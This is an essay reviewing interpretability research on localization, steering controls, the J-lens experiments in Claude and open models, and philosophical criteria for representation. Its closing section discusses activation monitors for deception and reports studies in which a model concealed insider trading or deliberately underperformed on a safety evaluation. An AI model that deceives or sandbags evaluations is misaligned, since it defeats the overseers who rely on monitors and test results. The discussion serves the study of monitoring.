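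Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with attention heads. They used probes to choose the 16 heads, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model, that best separated true from false answers. Steering these heads with mean differences made the model more truthful, while steering 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This difference is weak evidence that the chosen heads are special, because when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads did about as well as the chosen ones. Both sets came close to fine-tuning for truthfulness without restricting the heads. Five of 24 randomly sampled single heads also matched this fine-tuning, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

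Each of these edits changed only the selected heads, but its strength depended on the outputs of all the heads in the layer. An edit at a random head could therefore have relied on information from other heads in the layer. This weakens the claim that editing any head works, but it is also another reason not to infer from a successful edit that the edited head encoded the concept.

Location may matter more for deleting information than for changing answers. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models on personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group could change only that group's own random 5% of most of the weights, which gave the researchers a known location to check against. Existing unlearning methods suppressed the details in the model's answers but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back.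 A simple method erased the details much more robustly when given the correct location. This is evidence that correct localisation would help, but it does not show that anyone can yet achieve it. Facts that a model learns in ordinary training may be less neatly confined to particular weights.

The failures may occur partly because methods that look for large effects on the output find the wrong stage of the computation. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) reports that edits guided by causal tracing and attribution patching change the components that extract a fact for the answer more than those that look it up. It argues that this makes the edits less robust.

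### Controls for steering and patching

The simplest control is a random direction of the same length. If it changes the output as much as the named direction, the effect isn't specific. But this baseline is easy to beat. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the gradient, so almost any direction chosen for its effect will do better. If the named direction was produced by training, the baseline needs equivalent training. Wang and Veitch's random heads performed worse under a fixed recipe and did as well only when their edits were optimised too. Makelov and colleagues used random MLP weights for the same purpose.

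Pushes of equal length can also differ in size relative to normal activity. In the earlier layer with standard deviations of 2 and 0.2, a push of length 1 is half a standard deviation along one axis and five along the other. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiplied feature values by as much as 15. A more realistic experiment keeps pushes within the range that real inputs produce.

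Checking this range only along the patched direction can miss unnatural activations. In the two-coordinate example, the patched activation $(0, 1)$ has an ordinary projection onto $v$, because the patch copied that projection from a real run, but $h_2 = 1$ never occurs naturally. The whole activation can be checked with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average while allowing for the variance in each direction. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags patched activations with a distance above 2 and treats them as suspicious if they also have a sizeable effect. That default is too strict for a full activation. For normally distributed data in $d$ dimensions, the typical distance is about $\sqrt{d}$, or 28 for a vector of 768 numbers, so almost every natural activation would exceed 2. The distance on held-out natural activations is a better reference.

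A fixed limit on side effects in neutral text, such as Sadeghi and Becker's, guards against directions that score well by disrupting everything. Wang and Veitch instead plotted truthfulness against the change in next-word probabilities, which allows a comparison at any level of disruption. But tests on neutral text can miss side effects that appear only in certain contexts. In another of Grant and colleagues' examples, the same patched activation gives the intended class in one context and an unrelated third class in another, although neither the patch nor the context would produce that third class alone. The limit should therefore also apply to text close to the task.

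A refusal direction and a harmfulness direction could both pass all of these controls. Telling them apart requires a question whose expected answer differs under the two interpretations, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Answer words unrelated to refusal, such as "A" and "B" with their meanings swapped on half the trials, would remove the ambiguity of "No". Sparse autoencoder features chosen by output score need the same kind of test, because that score measures only whether a feature promotes certain words.

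## Experiments that split one concept into a readable part and an effective part

Researchers choose J-lens vectors for promoting words and a probe's direction for separating inputs. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two inside Claude models by splitting a concept's vector into a part made of J-lens vectors and a remainder. The remainder was much larger, but the J-lens part had most of the effect on the models' answers.

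### Swapping a spider for an ant

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The model has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens lists "spider" in the middle layers. *J-Space* (2026), a community article, reproduces this kind of readout in the small open model Gemma-3-4B, where "spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24 on a similar prompt.

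To find out whether the model uses this intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues exchange it for another. Let $v_s$ and $v_t$ be the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" at some layer. The procedure first finds the amounts $c_s$ and $c_t$ for which $c_s v_s + c_t v_t$ comes closest to the activation $h$. These amounts are the activation's coordinates. It then exchanges them:

$$h' = h + (c_t - c_s)\,v_s + (c_s - c_t)\,v_t$$

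For example, let $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (5.6, 0.8, 7)$. The activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", so swapping the two amounts gives $(4, 4, 7)$. The third number doesn't change because it lies outside the plane of the two vectors. The two amounts have to be fitted jointly because the vectors aren't orthogonal. The projection of $h$ onto $v_t$ is 4, although $h$ contains only 1 unit of "ant".

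Gurnee and colleagues make this exchange at every token position across a range of layers and let the rest of the network run as usual. The answer changes from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant. A vector that only made the model say "ant" would not do this. On 50 two-step questions like this one, the swap made the implied answer the model's top answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

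A second procedure, the clamp, tests the route by which a change takes effect. When researchers swap only the part of the spider representation outside the J-space, later layers might recompute "ant" from it and write the result along the J-lens vector for "ant", which would then change the answer. To block this route, researchers first run the unmodified model and record its coordinates along the relevant J-lens vectors. During the run with the swap, they keep resetting those coordinates to the recorded values and leave everything else free to change. Any effect that disappears under the clamp must have depended on a change in those coordinates.

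### The J-space part and the remainder

In the first comparison, the model thought of an item from a category, such as a sport, and named it in one word. To build a vector for each concept without the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to "Tell me about" the concept, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then approximated this vector with a nonnegative combination of 16 J-lens vectors. This J-space part typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, meaning its squared length.

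The researchers swapped one concept for another along each part separately, using changes of equal size. A swap succeeded if the new item started outside the model's ten most likely answers and reached the top five. The 59% in the table below is the share of swaps that met this standard, and the share of trials in which the model named a different item may be lower.

The second comparison used 90 two-step questions. For each unstated intermediate concept, such as "China", the researchers computed a mean-difference direction from prompts that implied the concept through different clues and asked different questions about it. The J-space part, now made of 25 J-lens vectors, accounted for about 10 to 15% of the variance. Here a swap counted as a success only if the implied answer became the model's first choice.

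| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item in top five | Two-step question: implied answer first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

The naming task changed the two parts by equal amounts, so it compares how sensitive the model is to each. The J-space part holds only 6.5% of the squared length, which makes the remainder about 3.8 times as long, so equal changes overstate what the J-space part contributes in an ordinary activation. Another experiment partly addresses this concern. The researchers told the model that they might have implanted a thought, added one part of a concept vector to the activations on the user's message, and asked what the model detected. The J-space part produced reports of the concept almost as often as pure J-lens vectors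 did. The remainder produced few reports, even at several times the strength.

The clamp adds little evidence in the naming task. Near the output, the J-lens vector for a word is almost the same as the direction that determines the word's logit, so holding the "rugby" coordinate fixed at every layer prevents the model from becoming much more likely to say "rugby", whatever route the information takes.

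This test is more informative for the two-step questions, because the measured answer is a different word from the intermediate. Swapping the remainder changed 28% of the answers, so the remainder does affect the output, but most of that effect depended on changes in the J-space. However, the clamp covers all the words in the probe's J-space part, up to 25 of them. If the list for "China" included "Beijing", the clamp would directly suppress the answer to a question about the capital.

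A large remainder doesn't by itself show that the concept can be read from it. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the model was given a JavaScript function and told to imagine it was Python. The researchers measured how strongly "python" appeared in the J-lens. They also built a probe for Python code and removed the probe's J-space part. They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 examples of each.

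The instruction typically raised the property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one. Text that had the property moved the probe by three to six. For example, a sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens's list. So a probe can read these properties well from outside the J-space, and either readout can respond strongly when the other does not.

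### When "Spanish" is in the readout but has no effect

Gurnee and colleagues next kept the concept the same and varied the task. They showed Sonnet 4.5 short passages in a language that the text never named. For a Spanish passage, the model had to do one of four things:

- name the language;
- answer a question that depends on it, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it;
- continue the passage;
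- say whether the passage switches language partway through.

"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all four tasks. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens. After the swap, the model labeled the passage as French and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, "Bonjour" instead of "Hola", and the franc instead of the peseta. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

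Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers in the first two tasks on nearly every trial and had little effect on the other two. Swaps often fail for uninteresting reasons, but this one clearly worked on the same passages when the task was to name the language, which makes its lack of effect on continuation much more believable.

A J-lens readout therefore doesn't show that the model uses a concept in a particular task, even though the lens is built from causal effects. Those effects are averages over other prompts, and the effect in that task can be much smaller. Here, the swap at the question's tokens changes the language the model names but barely affects the continuation.

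The model must still be using information about the passage's language, since it continues in Spanish. It may encode the language a second time outside the J-space, or it could read it from the words of the passage, which the swap did not change. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, so it is stronger evidence that the readout can include a word a task doesn't use than that the model encodes the language in two separate formats.

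### A line length that the lens doesn't show

The opposite mismatch occurred with line lengths. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, recall earlier findings that language models count the characters in a line because the count helps them predict where the line will end. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages with lines of roughly equal width and asked it to continue the text, to state the number of characters in a line, or to give the first letter of that number. They also swapped every number in the forties for the matching number in the sixties at every token position.

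| Task | Normal result | Numbers in the J-lens readout | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | Line breaks at about the right width | None | No change |
| State the count | "46" | At 20 positions | "65" |
| Give the count's first letter | "F" | At more than 20 positions | "S" |

These results are for one passage, but the averages over eleven passages followed the same pattern. The last task is the most interesting because the model never outputs a number, yet the count still appears in the J-space and changing it changes the letter.

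When the model only continues the text, it breaks lines correctly even though the lens shows no number, so an empty readout doesn't mean the model isn't using the information. The failed swap adds little evidence, because swapping two coordinates that are both close to zero hardly changes the activation.

Whether a concept enters the J-space seems to depend partly on how the model has to use it. In another test, the model read the same passage after being told either to predict the next word or to name that word's part of speech. It predicted an adjective when asked for the next word, but "adjective" appeared in the readout only when it was asked for the part of speech.

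### Where swaps fail

A swap in the J-space often fails even when the task is flexible. In the widest test, Gurnee and colleagues tried these swaps on questions about countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four items and four questions, such as a country's capital, language and continent. If the model represents "France" in a form that many later computations can use, a single swap to "China" should change all four answers.

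The swap between France and China made the implied answer the model's first choice, but only 76 of the 192 swaps did so. At double strength, which subtracts twice as much of the old concept and adds twice as much of the new one, 101 succeeded. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries worked, but none of the swaps between number words did. After most failed swaps, the model still gave the right answer for the original item.

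Success depended on how well the original activation aligned with the item's J-lens vector. Countries aligned best and number words worst. Gurnee and colleagues give two possible explanations for the result with number words: the model may compute with small integers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for those words. If the first is right, the J-space has no role in these answers. It may still have one if the second is right, because the lens would have found the wrong vectors.

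A longer calculation suggests that both may be right in places. When Sonnet 4.5 computed "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", swapping either intermediate result, 21 or 42, changed the answer as the arithmetic required. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model answer 70, and replacing 21 with 63 made it far more likely to answer 133, which is twice 63 plus 7. But swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition apparently happens outside the J-space.

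Timing can also prevent a swap from working. *MicroLens* (2026) examined prompts in Gemma-3-4B that ask for a word's opposite. Exchanging "undue" for "rural" at four times the normal strength changed the answer from "due" to "urban", but only in layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the J-lens did not yet show either word. From layer 21 onwards, later tokens had already retrieved the information from the original word, so changing that word came too late. The swap between "comfortable" and "unfold" did not work at any layer, because the lens did not rank "comfortable" among its top five words until layer 23. A swap may therefore fail because the lens finds the concept too late, rather than because the model never uses it.

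### How much of the advantage is built in

The J-space part might have more effect than the remainder simply because of how the researchers found it. Suppose a concept changes a layer's average activation by $(1, 4)$, and the gradient of the measured output is $(1, 0)$. The part of the change along the gradient, $(1, 0)$, makes up only 1/17 of the squared length, about 6%, but has all of the effect. The remainder, $(0, 4)$, has none. In any linear network, the part of a vector along the gradient has all of the vector's effect, so a small part can have a large effect without a special region for thought.

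The J-lens uses averaged derivatives, so its construction doesn't make the real split this extreme. But the objection is strong for the naming task, where the researchers measured whether the model says a word, using vectors they chose for making it say that word. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they expected some relationship there. Erik Hoel likewise objects in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that the focus on what a model can report is already present in the mathematics.

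Averaging over prompts also favours directions whose effects are consistent across contexts, as Ostrow and colleagues showed. These directions should therefore work in many different prompts, which is part of what the test with France and China measures.

The two-step questions are harder to explain this way. The vector for "ant" comes from effects on the word "ant", but the measured output is "6". The "ant" vector could still contain a little of the vector for "6", and the swap would then insert the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediates or the answers in different ranges of layers. If the intermediate swap worked by inserting the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth.

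Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, finds this persuasive. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited, Nanda considers a rival explanation of how the model answers questions such as what the capital of the country that makes champagne is. The model might add a general "French" direction to a "capital city" direction and get "Paris" without first identifying France. In that case, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should be about equally effective, but in the original experiment they were not in the layers between the two steps. When Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated the experiment on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, however, the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts Nanda examined.

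The difference in depth supports the claim that the model computes an intermediate step and uses it. It doesn't show that the J-space part would still beat the remainder if the researchers had not selected it for its effects. A test of that would compare the J-space part with an equally large part of the same probe, chosen for its effects in some other way.

Other experiments in the paper suggest that J-lens vectors do more than promote their own words. Sixty-three prompts implied a concept without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. The model then had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the "France" vector in the early part of the J-space's working range hardly affected the first task. In the second, it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake, even though the vector promotes that word on average. This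 makes sense if the model needs to represent the country in order to avoid it, but not if the vector simply pushes the model towards saying "France". Removing the vector in later layers made "France" less likely in both tasks.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token position, but kept any that corresponded to the model's ten most likely next tokens. Doing this across a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. Because the vectors for the likely next tokens were kept, the damage can't come simply from suppressing the answer.

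Finally, the derivatives may not be essential. Gurnee and colleagues built another set of vectors from activations recorded just before a word appears naturally in a text. They subtracted the average for other words and corrected for the covariance, as Fisher's formula does. When the concept was a single token, swaps along these vectors worked about as often as swaps along J-lens vectors. They also worked for longer names, where the J-lens does badly. Exchanging "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But these vectors come from moments when the model is about to produce the word, so they too favour concepts that the model can express in words.

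### Results on open models

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) repeated the main experiments on three open models. Qwen3.6-27B is an ordinary transformer, while Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125 run the same layers several times.

| Swap succeeds in | Claude models | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | 59–88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
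| Two-step questions | 54–70% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| One swap, many questions | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |

The results for Qwen are close to those for Claude. Huginn has the highest success rate on naming and the lowest on two-step questions. Success at changing the word a model says is therefore poor evidence that the same vectors can redirect its reasoning, which is another reason to give the naming results less weight. Some of the difference may arise because Huginn is less capable, since it is far smaller than Qwen.

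The contrast between tasks has replicated less well. In the line-length experiment, Wang and Reid found it only in Ouro, where the count was readable when the question asked for it and not otherwise. *JLence*, a one-person reproduction on Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, found that a swap from France to China changed the capital, language, continent and currency together. But the swap from Spanish to French also made the models continue the passage in French, and in Gemma-2-9B the swap to China made the model give Beijing as the capital of Germany.

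*JLence* suggests that the selective effect appears only in larger models. The interventions may also differ. Gurnee and colleagues changed only the question's tokens, and a change that also covered the passage or its continuation could easily alter the language of the output. In a related test, removing a fixed set of 40 J-space directions from Gemma-2-9B reduced performance on multi-step reasoning by 36%, compared with 32% for random directions. The original experiment chose the directions to remove separately at each position, so this test doesn't closely replicate it.

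*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) provides the most direct counterexample. It studied whether Llama-3.1-8B accepts a value shown to it in an arithmetic task, and exchanged parts of the activation between runs where the model accepted the value and runs where it did not. Exchanging only the J-space part left acceptance at 45 to 47%, while exchanging either the remainder alone or the whole activation reduced it to zero. This held whether the J-space part contained 5 or 200 J-lens vectors.

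Here the remainder had all the effect. The Claude experiments used concepts that have their own words, such as "spider" and "China", whereas a decision to accept a number may not have one. This experiment also exchanged the whole remainder at its natural size, including anything else that differed between the two runs, while the Claude researchers exchanged only the remainder of one concept's vector. The result therefore doesn't contradict the findings on two-step questions, but it shows that the J-space part isn't always the effective one.

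The J-space may also lack what the model uses for relations between concepts. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) found that variations of a sentence produced nearly the same top words in the J-lens, and these words did not show who acted and who was acted on. Interventions in the J-space did not change which role the model assigned to whom, but steering along the same directions at the same places had a narrow effect on what two of the three models said about the roles.

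## When encoded information counts as a representation

The rings in a tree's trunk carry information about its age, but nothing the tree does depends on the number of rings, and few people would say that the tree represents how old it is. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) links the difference between information and representation to error. It defines information as whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history, and holds that information is always true, whereas a representation can be false. A drought can make a tree grow an extra ring, which misleads the person counting, but the tree hasn't made a mistake about its age.

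A successful probe shows that a network's activations carry information about a concept, much as a tree's rings carry information about its age. The network must meet some further condition to count as representing the concept, and philosophers have proposed several.

### Harding's three conditions

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) took conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept and turned each into an experiment. A layer's activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform a task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding calls these conditions building blocks for a theory of representation and doesn't claim they are a strict definition.

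The conditions apply to a layer's activations over a whole set of inputs, but one can test a single direction in much the same way. Suppose the projection onto a direction $v$ is usually near +1 when a sentence's subject is singular and near −1 when it is plural.

The test for information is an ordinary probe. The direction passes if the probe can distinguish singular from plural on new sentences using only $v \cdot h$.

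To test whether the model uses this information, one sets the projection onto $v$ to 0, where the probe is undecided, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. After "The man with the children", the model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it relies on $v$ for number, the two should move towards 50% each. If the output instead changed to 99% "was" and 1% "were", it might also be worse, but the model would still distinguish singular from plural, so the intervention must have disturbed something else, such as tense.

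For this reason, Harding requires probes for all other properties to give nearly the same predictions before and after the intervention. Researchers can only approximate this, because they can't train a probe for every property. The intervention must also make every plausible probe for number less certain, including probes that read other directions. Otherwise, researchers could miss the model's use of one copy of the information because a second copy remains. Amnesic probing removes as much of the property as it can, which is more than this test needs.

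The third condition requires a case where the model gets something wrong. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the model has treated "waltzes" as a verb. To check, the researcher changes the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, leaves everything else alone, and sees whether BERT now rates the sentence as more acceptable.

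For the number direction, suppose the model continues "The man with the children" with "are". There are three possible results:

| Reading along v | Answer after setting v to "singular" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | "is" | The activation misrepresented the subject's number |
| Plural | Still "are" | The wrong reading along v didn't cause the error by itself |
| Already singular | No correction to make | Later layers ignored or misused a correct signal |

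If $v$ didn't generally vary with number, it wouldn't represent number, so its value on this sentence couldn't be a mistake about number.

A direction that simply promoted the word "is" would also produce the first result, and it would vary with number too, since "is" follows singular subjects. A better experiment would measure several outputs that depend on number, such as the model's choice between "himself" and "themselves".

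Not everyone thinks the third condition, misrepresentation, is necessary. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its own purposes, and Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that concern only information and its role in behaviour. Harding's test for misrepresentation does presuppose use, because correcting a direction that the model doesn't use can't improve the output. But the condition adds a way to explain particular errors, which is a large part of why people want to know what a model represents.

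### Causes and consumers

Even a direction that passes all these tests may not have an obvious name. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a state's content depends on what causes the state or on how its consumers (the parts of the system that respond to it) use it. Fred Dretske's work is the usual starting point for the first approach, and Ruth Millikan's for the second.

The standard example is a group of cells in a frog's brain that respond to small, dark, moving things and trigger a snap of the tongue. If their content depends on what activates them, the cells represent something small, dark and moving. If their content depends on their consumers, the systems that use their signals, they represent food, because snapping only benefits the frog when the thing is food. Suppose someone flicks a black pellet past the frog. The first account implies that the cells represented the pellet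 accurately, even though the frog got no food. The second implies that they misrepresented it. So whether an error has occurred can depend on the theory of content.

The causal approach faces a well-known difficulty, Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. If a state represents whatever causes it, the frog's cells represent "fly or pellet" and are never wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) says any theory of representation must face this problem. Dretske did not think covariation was enough, and *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) credits him with explicitly distinguishing carrying information from representing. The usual remedy is to give the state a function, so that it represents what it is supposed to indicate, which brings the two approaches closer together.

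In a network, probes describe an activation by its causes, while the J-lens and other output-based lenses describe it by its effects. A probe would label the direction $v$ "singular subject", and a lens might label it "is". Both labels could be accurate even though they differ. The refusal direction is a less clear case, since a probe trained on ordinary requests could label it "harmful" while a lens lists words of apology.

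Neither tool fully implements the philosophical account it resembles. Classifiers aren't designed to track causes, as Weiskopf (2021) points out about brain research in *What Decoding Can't Do*, and they work just as well when the label is an effect of the activity. A lens leaves out Millikan's question of what has to be true for the consumer's response to succeed. The response "is" succeeds when the subject is singular, so a full consumer account of $v$ might agree with the probe. A disagreement between the labels is therefore a reason to look at more inputs and outputs before concluding that the theories of content disagree.

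Consumer accounts also usually appeal to the past successes that explain why the system has the state. In animals, this history is largely evolution. Training is the natural substitute in a network, but Harding notes that current models go through pretraining and then tuning, which have different objectives. A direction could acquire one function in pretraining and another in tuning, and there is no agreed rule about which function fixes its content.

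### The same dispute about brains

Neuroscientists debated this question before interpretability researchers did. They train classifiers on scans of a brain region to tell what a person is looking at, and often conclude that the region represents whatever the classifier can recover. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the assumption behind this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false.

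The dictum has a reasonable basis. A neuron can plausibly compute something like a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear classifier does. If a linear classifier can extract information from a brain region, the next stage of the brain should be able to as well. This is also the usual argument for linear probes in language models.

Ritchie and colleagues reply that even linear classifiers are greedy, meaning they use any difference that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Their best example is visual motion. Most cells in V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion, encode its direction, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex, V1. Yet in one study they cite, a classifier using brain scans identified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. V1's higher score seems to come from a bias in its overall response that has little to do with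 how either area encodes motion.

Failed decoding can also mislead. In macaques, recordings from single cells show that certain areas strongly represent the identity of faces, but a classifier could not recover identity from scans of the same areas. Successful decoding, in turn, does not reveal the format of the information. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded binary representations of numbers from features of their decimal form, which was possible because one form maps systematically onto the other.

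Part of this critique doesn't apply to artificial networks, because researchers can record every number in a network exactly, whereas a brain scan blurs together the activity of many cells. But linear classifiers trained on networks still use any information that helps them classify, as the restaurant probes that read the wrong sentiment showed.

A link between encoded information and behaviour is evidence that the information is a representation, but Ritchie and colleagues don't think it is enough. In one experiment, people judged the shapes of objects, and classifiers could recover the shape category from two visual regions. The category was easier to decode when the person answered correctly in only one of these regions, which suggests that only this region's information guided the answers. But a region can also carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses. Ritchie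 and colleagues would prefer a psychological model that predicts behaviour from the structure of the activity. For example, people tend to categorise an object faster when its activity pattern lies further from the classifier's boundary. This is better evidence, but it is still correlational. Interventions would provide stronger evidence, and they are far easier to carry out in a neural network than in a brain.

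### How much to require

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare three standards for when a state counts as a representation. The first requires only that the state carry information. The second requires that it carry relevant information in a form the system could use, and the third requires that the system actually use that information. They don't rank the three, because each suits different research.

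The best argument for the weaker standards is that many scientific questions aren't about what the system does with the information. Shen and colleagues give the example of privacy. If a speech model's activations identify the speaker, anyone who obtains them can find out who was talking, whether or not the model uses that fact. An engineer building a brain-controlled prosthetic arm needs a readable signal of the intended movement, and a signal that moves no muscle may be ideal. Someone who fine-tunes a model for a new task can also use information that the original model ignored.

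Decodability also helps explain what layers of processing are for. The signals leaving the retina already contain the information needed to identify an object. Later stages can't add information about the image, but they can put it in a form that a simple decoder can read. Someone who counted information as represented only when the system uses it would still need another term for this change in form.

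Those who want a stricter standard object that the weaker ones count too much information as representation. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A person who navigates with the map uses only the information about the streets. If all information counts as representation, then the map represents the ink, a heart rate represents excitement, and saying that a network represents something explains almost nothing about its behaviour.

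The weakest standard also can't explain how a representation could be wrong. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses who reaches too far left for an object on the right. The person's visual system carries as much information about the object's location as it did without the glasses, so explaining the failed reach requires knowing how the brain uses that information.

The stricter standard also has problems. Showing that a state affects behaviour doesn't establish what the state represents. After decades of work on frogs, researchers still debate what the cells that detect prey represent. Whether a state counts as a representation can also depend on the task. In the experiment with Spanish passages, the "Spanish" coordinate would count as a representation when the model named the language but probably not when it continued the text. Harding accepts this and defines representation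 relative to a task.

The stricter standard is right for explaining why a model gave a particular answer, because information the model ignored can't be part of the explanation. It is needlessly strict for finding out what someone could extract from the activations.

### What researchers mean by "encode"

Interpretability papers use "encode" for several points on this scale. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) equates encoding with mutual information, which measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the concept. An awkward consequence is that, under a mild assumption, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does, so processing the sentence adds no information about its grammar.

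*Conditional probing* (2021) avoids this by measuring how much better a probe from a limited family can predict the property from the activation and a baseline together than from the baseline alone. With word identity as the baseline, a probe gets no credit for memorising that "dog" is usually a noun.

Ding and Zhang also require the probe to distinguish matched questions. They count a model as encoding the answer to a causal question if a probe recovers the answer, if the probe gives the opposite answer when a minimal change to the question reverses the right one, and if control directions do no better than chance. Matching the questions makes it harder for the probe to rely on wording, but the criterion doesn't require the model to use the encoded answer.

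The strictest of these definitions comes from an Alignment Forum post by Fabien, then at the AI auditing organisation SaferAI. Under it, a direction encodes a concept if every activation splits into a part along the direction that depends only on the concept and a perpendicular part that depends only on everything else. To test this, Fabien runs a model on "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is", then combines the part along the direction from the first run with the perpendicular part from the second. If the direction encodes gender, the output should match that of the first run.

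| Definition | What it requires | Includes information the model doesn't use |
|---|---|---|
| *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* | Any statistical dependence | Yes |
| *Conditional probing* | A better prediction than the baseline alone gives | Yes |
| Ding and Zhang | A probe that reverses when the right answer does | Yes |
| Fabien's patching test | An output that follows the patched part | No |

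Fabien's definition and test aren't quite equivalent, according to a footnote in the post. In the layer with three numbers, $h_1$ doesn't meet the definition because the unused $h_2$ also varies with the concept, but it passes the test because the test ignores unused copies.

The test also doesn't penalize a direction for capturing too much. A direction that carried everything relevant to the output would succeed every time, so Fabien checks each direction on unrelated concepts too. The test needs pairs of prompts that differ in only one concept, which are easy to write for gender but hard for most other concepts.

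In GPT-J, directions from ordinary probes did badly on the test, hardly better than the difference between the unembedding vectors for "she" and "he". Fabien then trained a direction to make the patches succeed. It worked well on new prompts, including French ones, although all the training prompts were in English. The same method failed for the political left and right. Fabien later became less enthusiastic, because the method did much worse on ordinary web text with the names and pronouns swapped, and ablating the gender direction didn't consistently reduce bias on benchmarks. A direction trained this way may also have the problem that Makelov and colleagues found, in which a patch succeeds by activating a dormant pathway.

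Harding raises a different objection to patching between prompts. The patch inserts the activation from the other prompt's run, so it corrects an error only if that activation was correct. Researchers can therefore use patching to test for misrepresentation only if they already know that the model represented the concept correctly in the other run.

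## What each kind of evidence can support in a safety claim

A company might base part of its argument that a model is safe on the model's internals. It could claim that a monitor reading the activations will catch the model deceiving people, that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test, that an audit found no hidden intent, or that the model accepts some statement as true. Decodability provides much of the support needed for a claim about a monitor, but little evidence of why a model behaved well. The value of an audit that found nothing depends on how good the search was, and whether a model accepts a statement depends partly on what "accepts" means.

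### Detecting deception

A monitor has to raise an alarm when the model deceives someone and stay quiet otherwise. This requires the activation along the monitored direction to rise when the model deceives, but it doesn't require the model to use that direction for anything. The difficult part is getting this correlation to hold in conversations unlike those used to train the monitor.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using simple material, such as responses under contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. AUROCs on the test datasets ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe detected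 95 to 99% of deceptive ones.

Those are good numbers, but a 1% false-alarm rate is high if deception is rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million responses, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. That may be acceptable if each alarm only triggers a check that takes more resources, but not if each alarm cuts the user off. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues didn't think the probes were good enough yet to be a robust defence.

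Results on a related problem, detecting unfaithful reasoning, vary much more. A model's written reasoning is unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer, which can happen without any intent to deceive. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, compared several detectors, including probes of the kind Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used. The table gives balanced accuracy for the model Qwen3. This is the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful reasoning, so guessing scores 50%.

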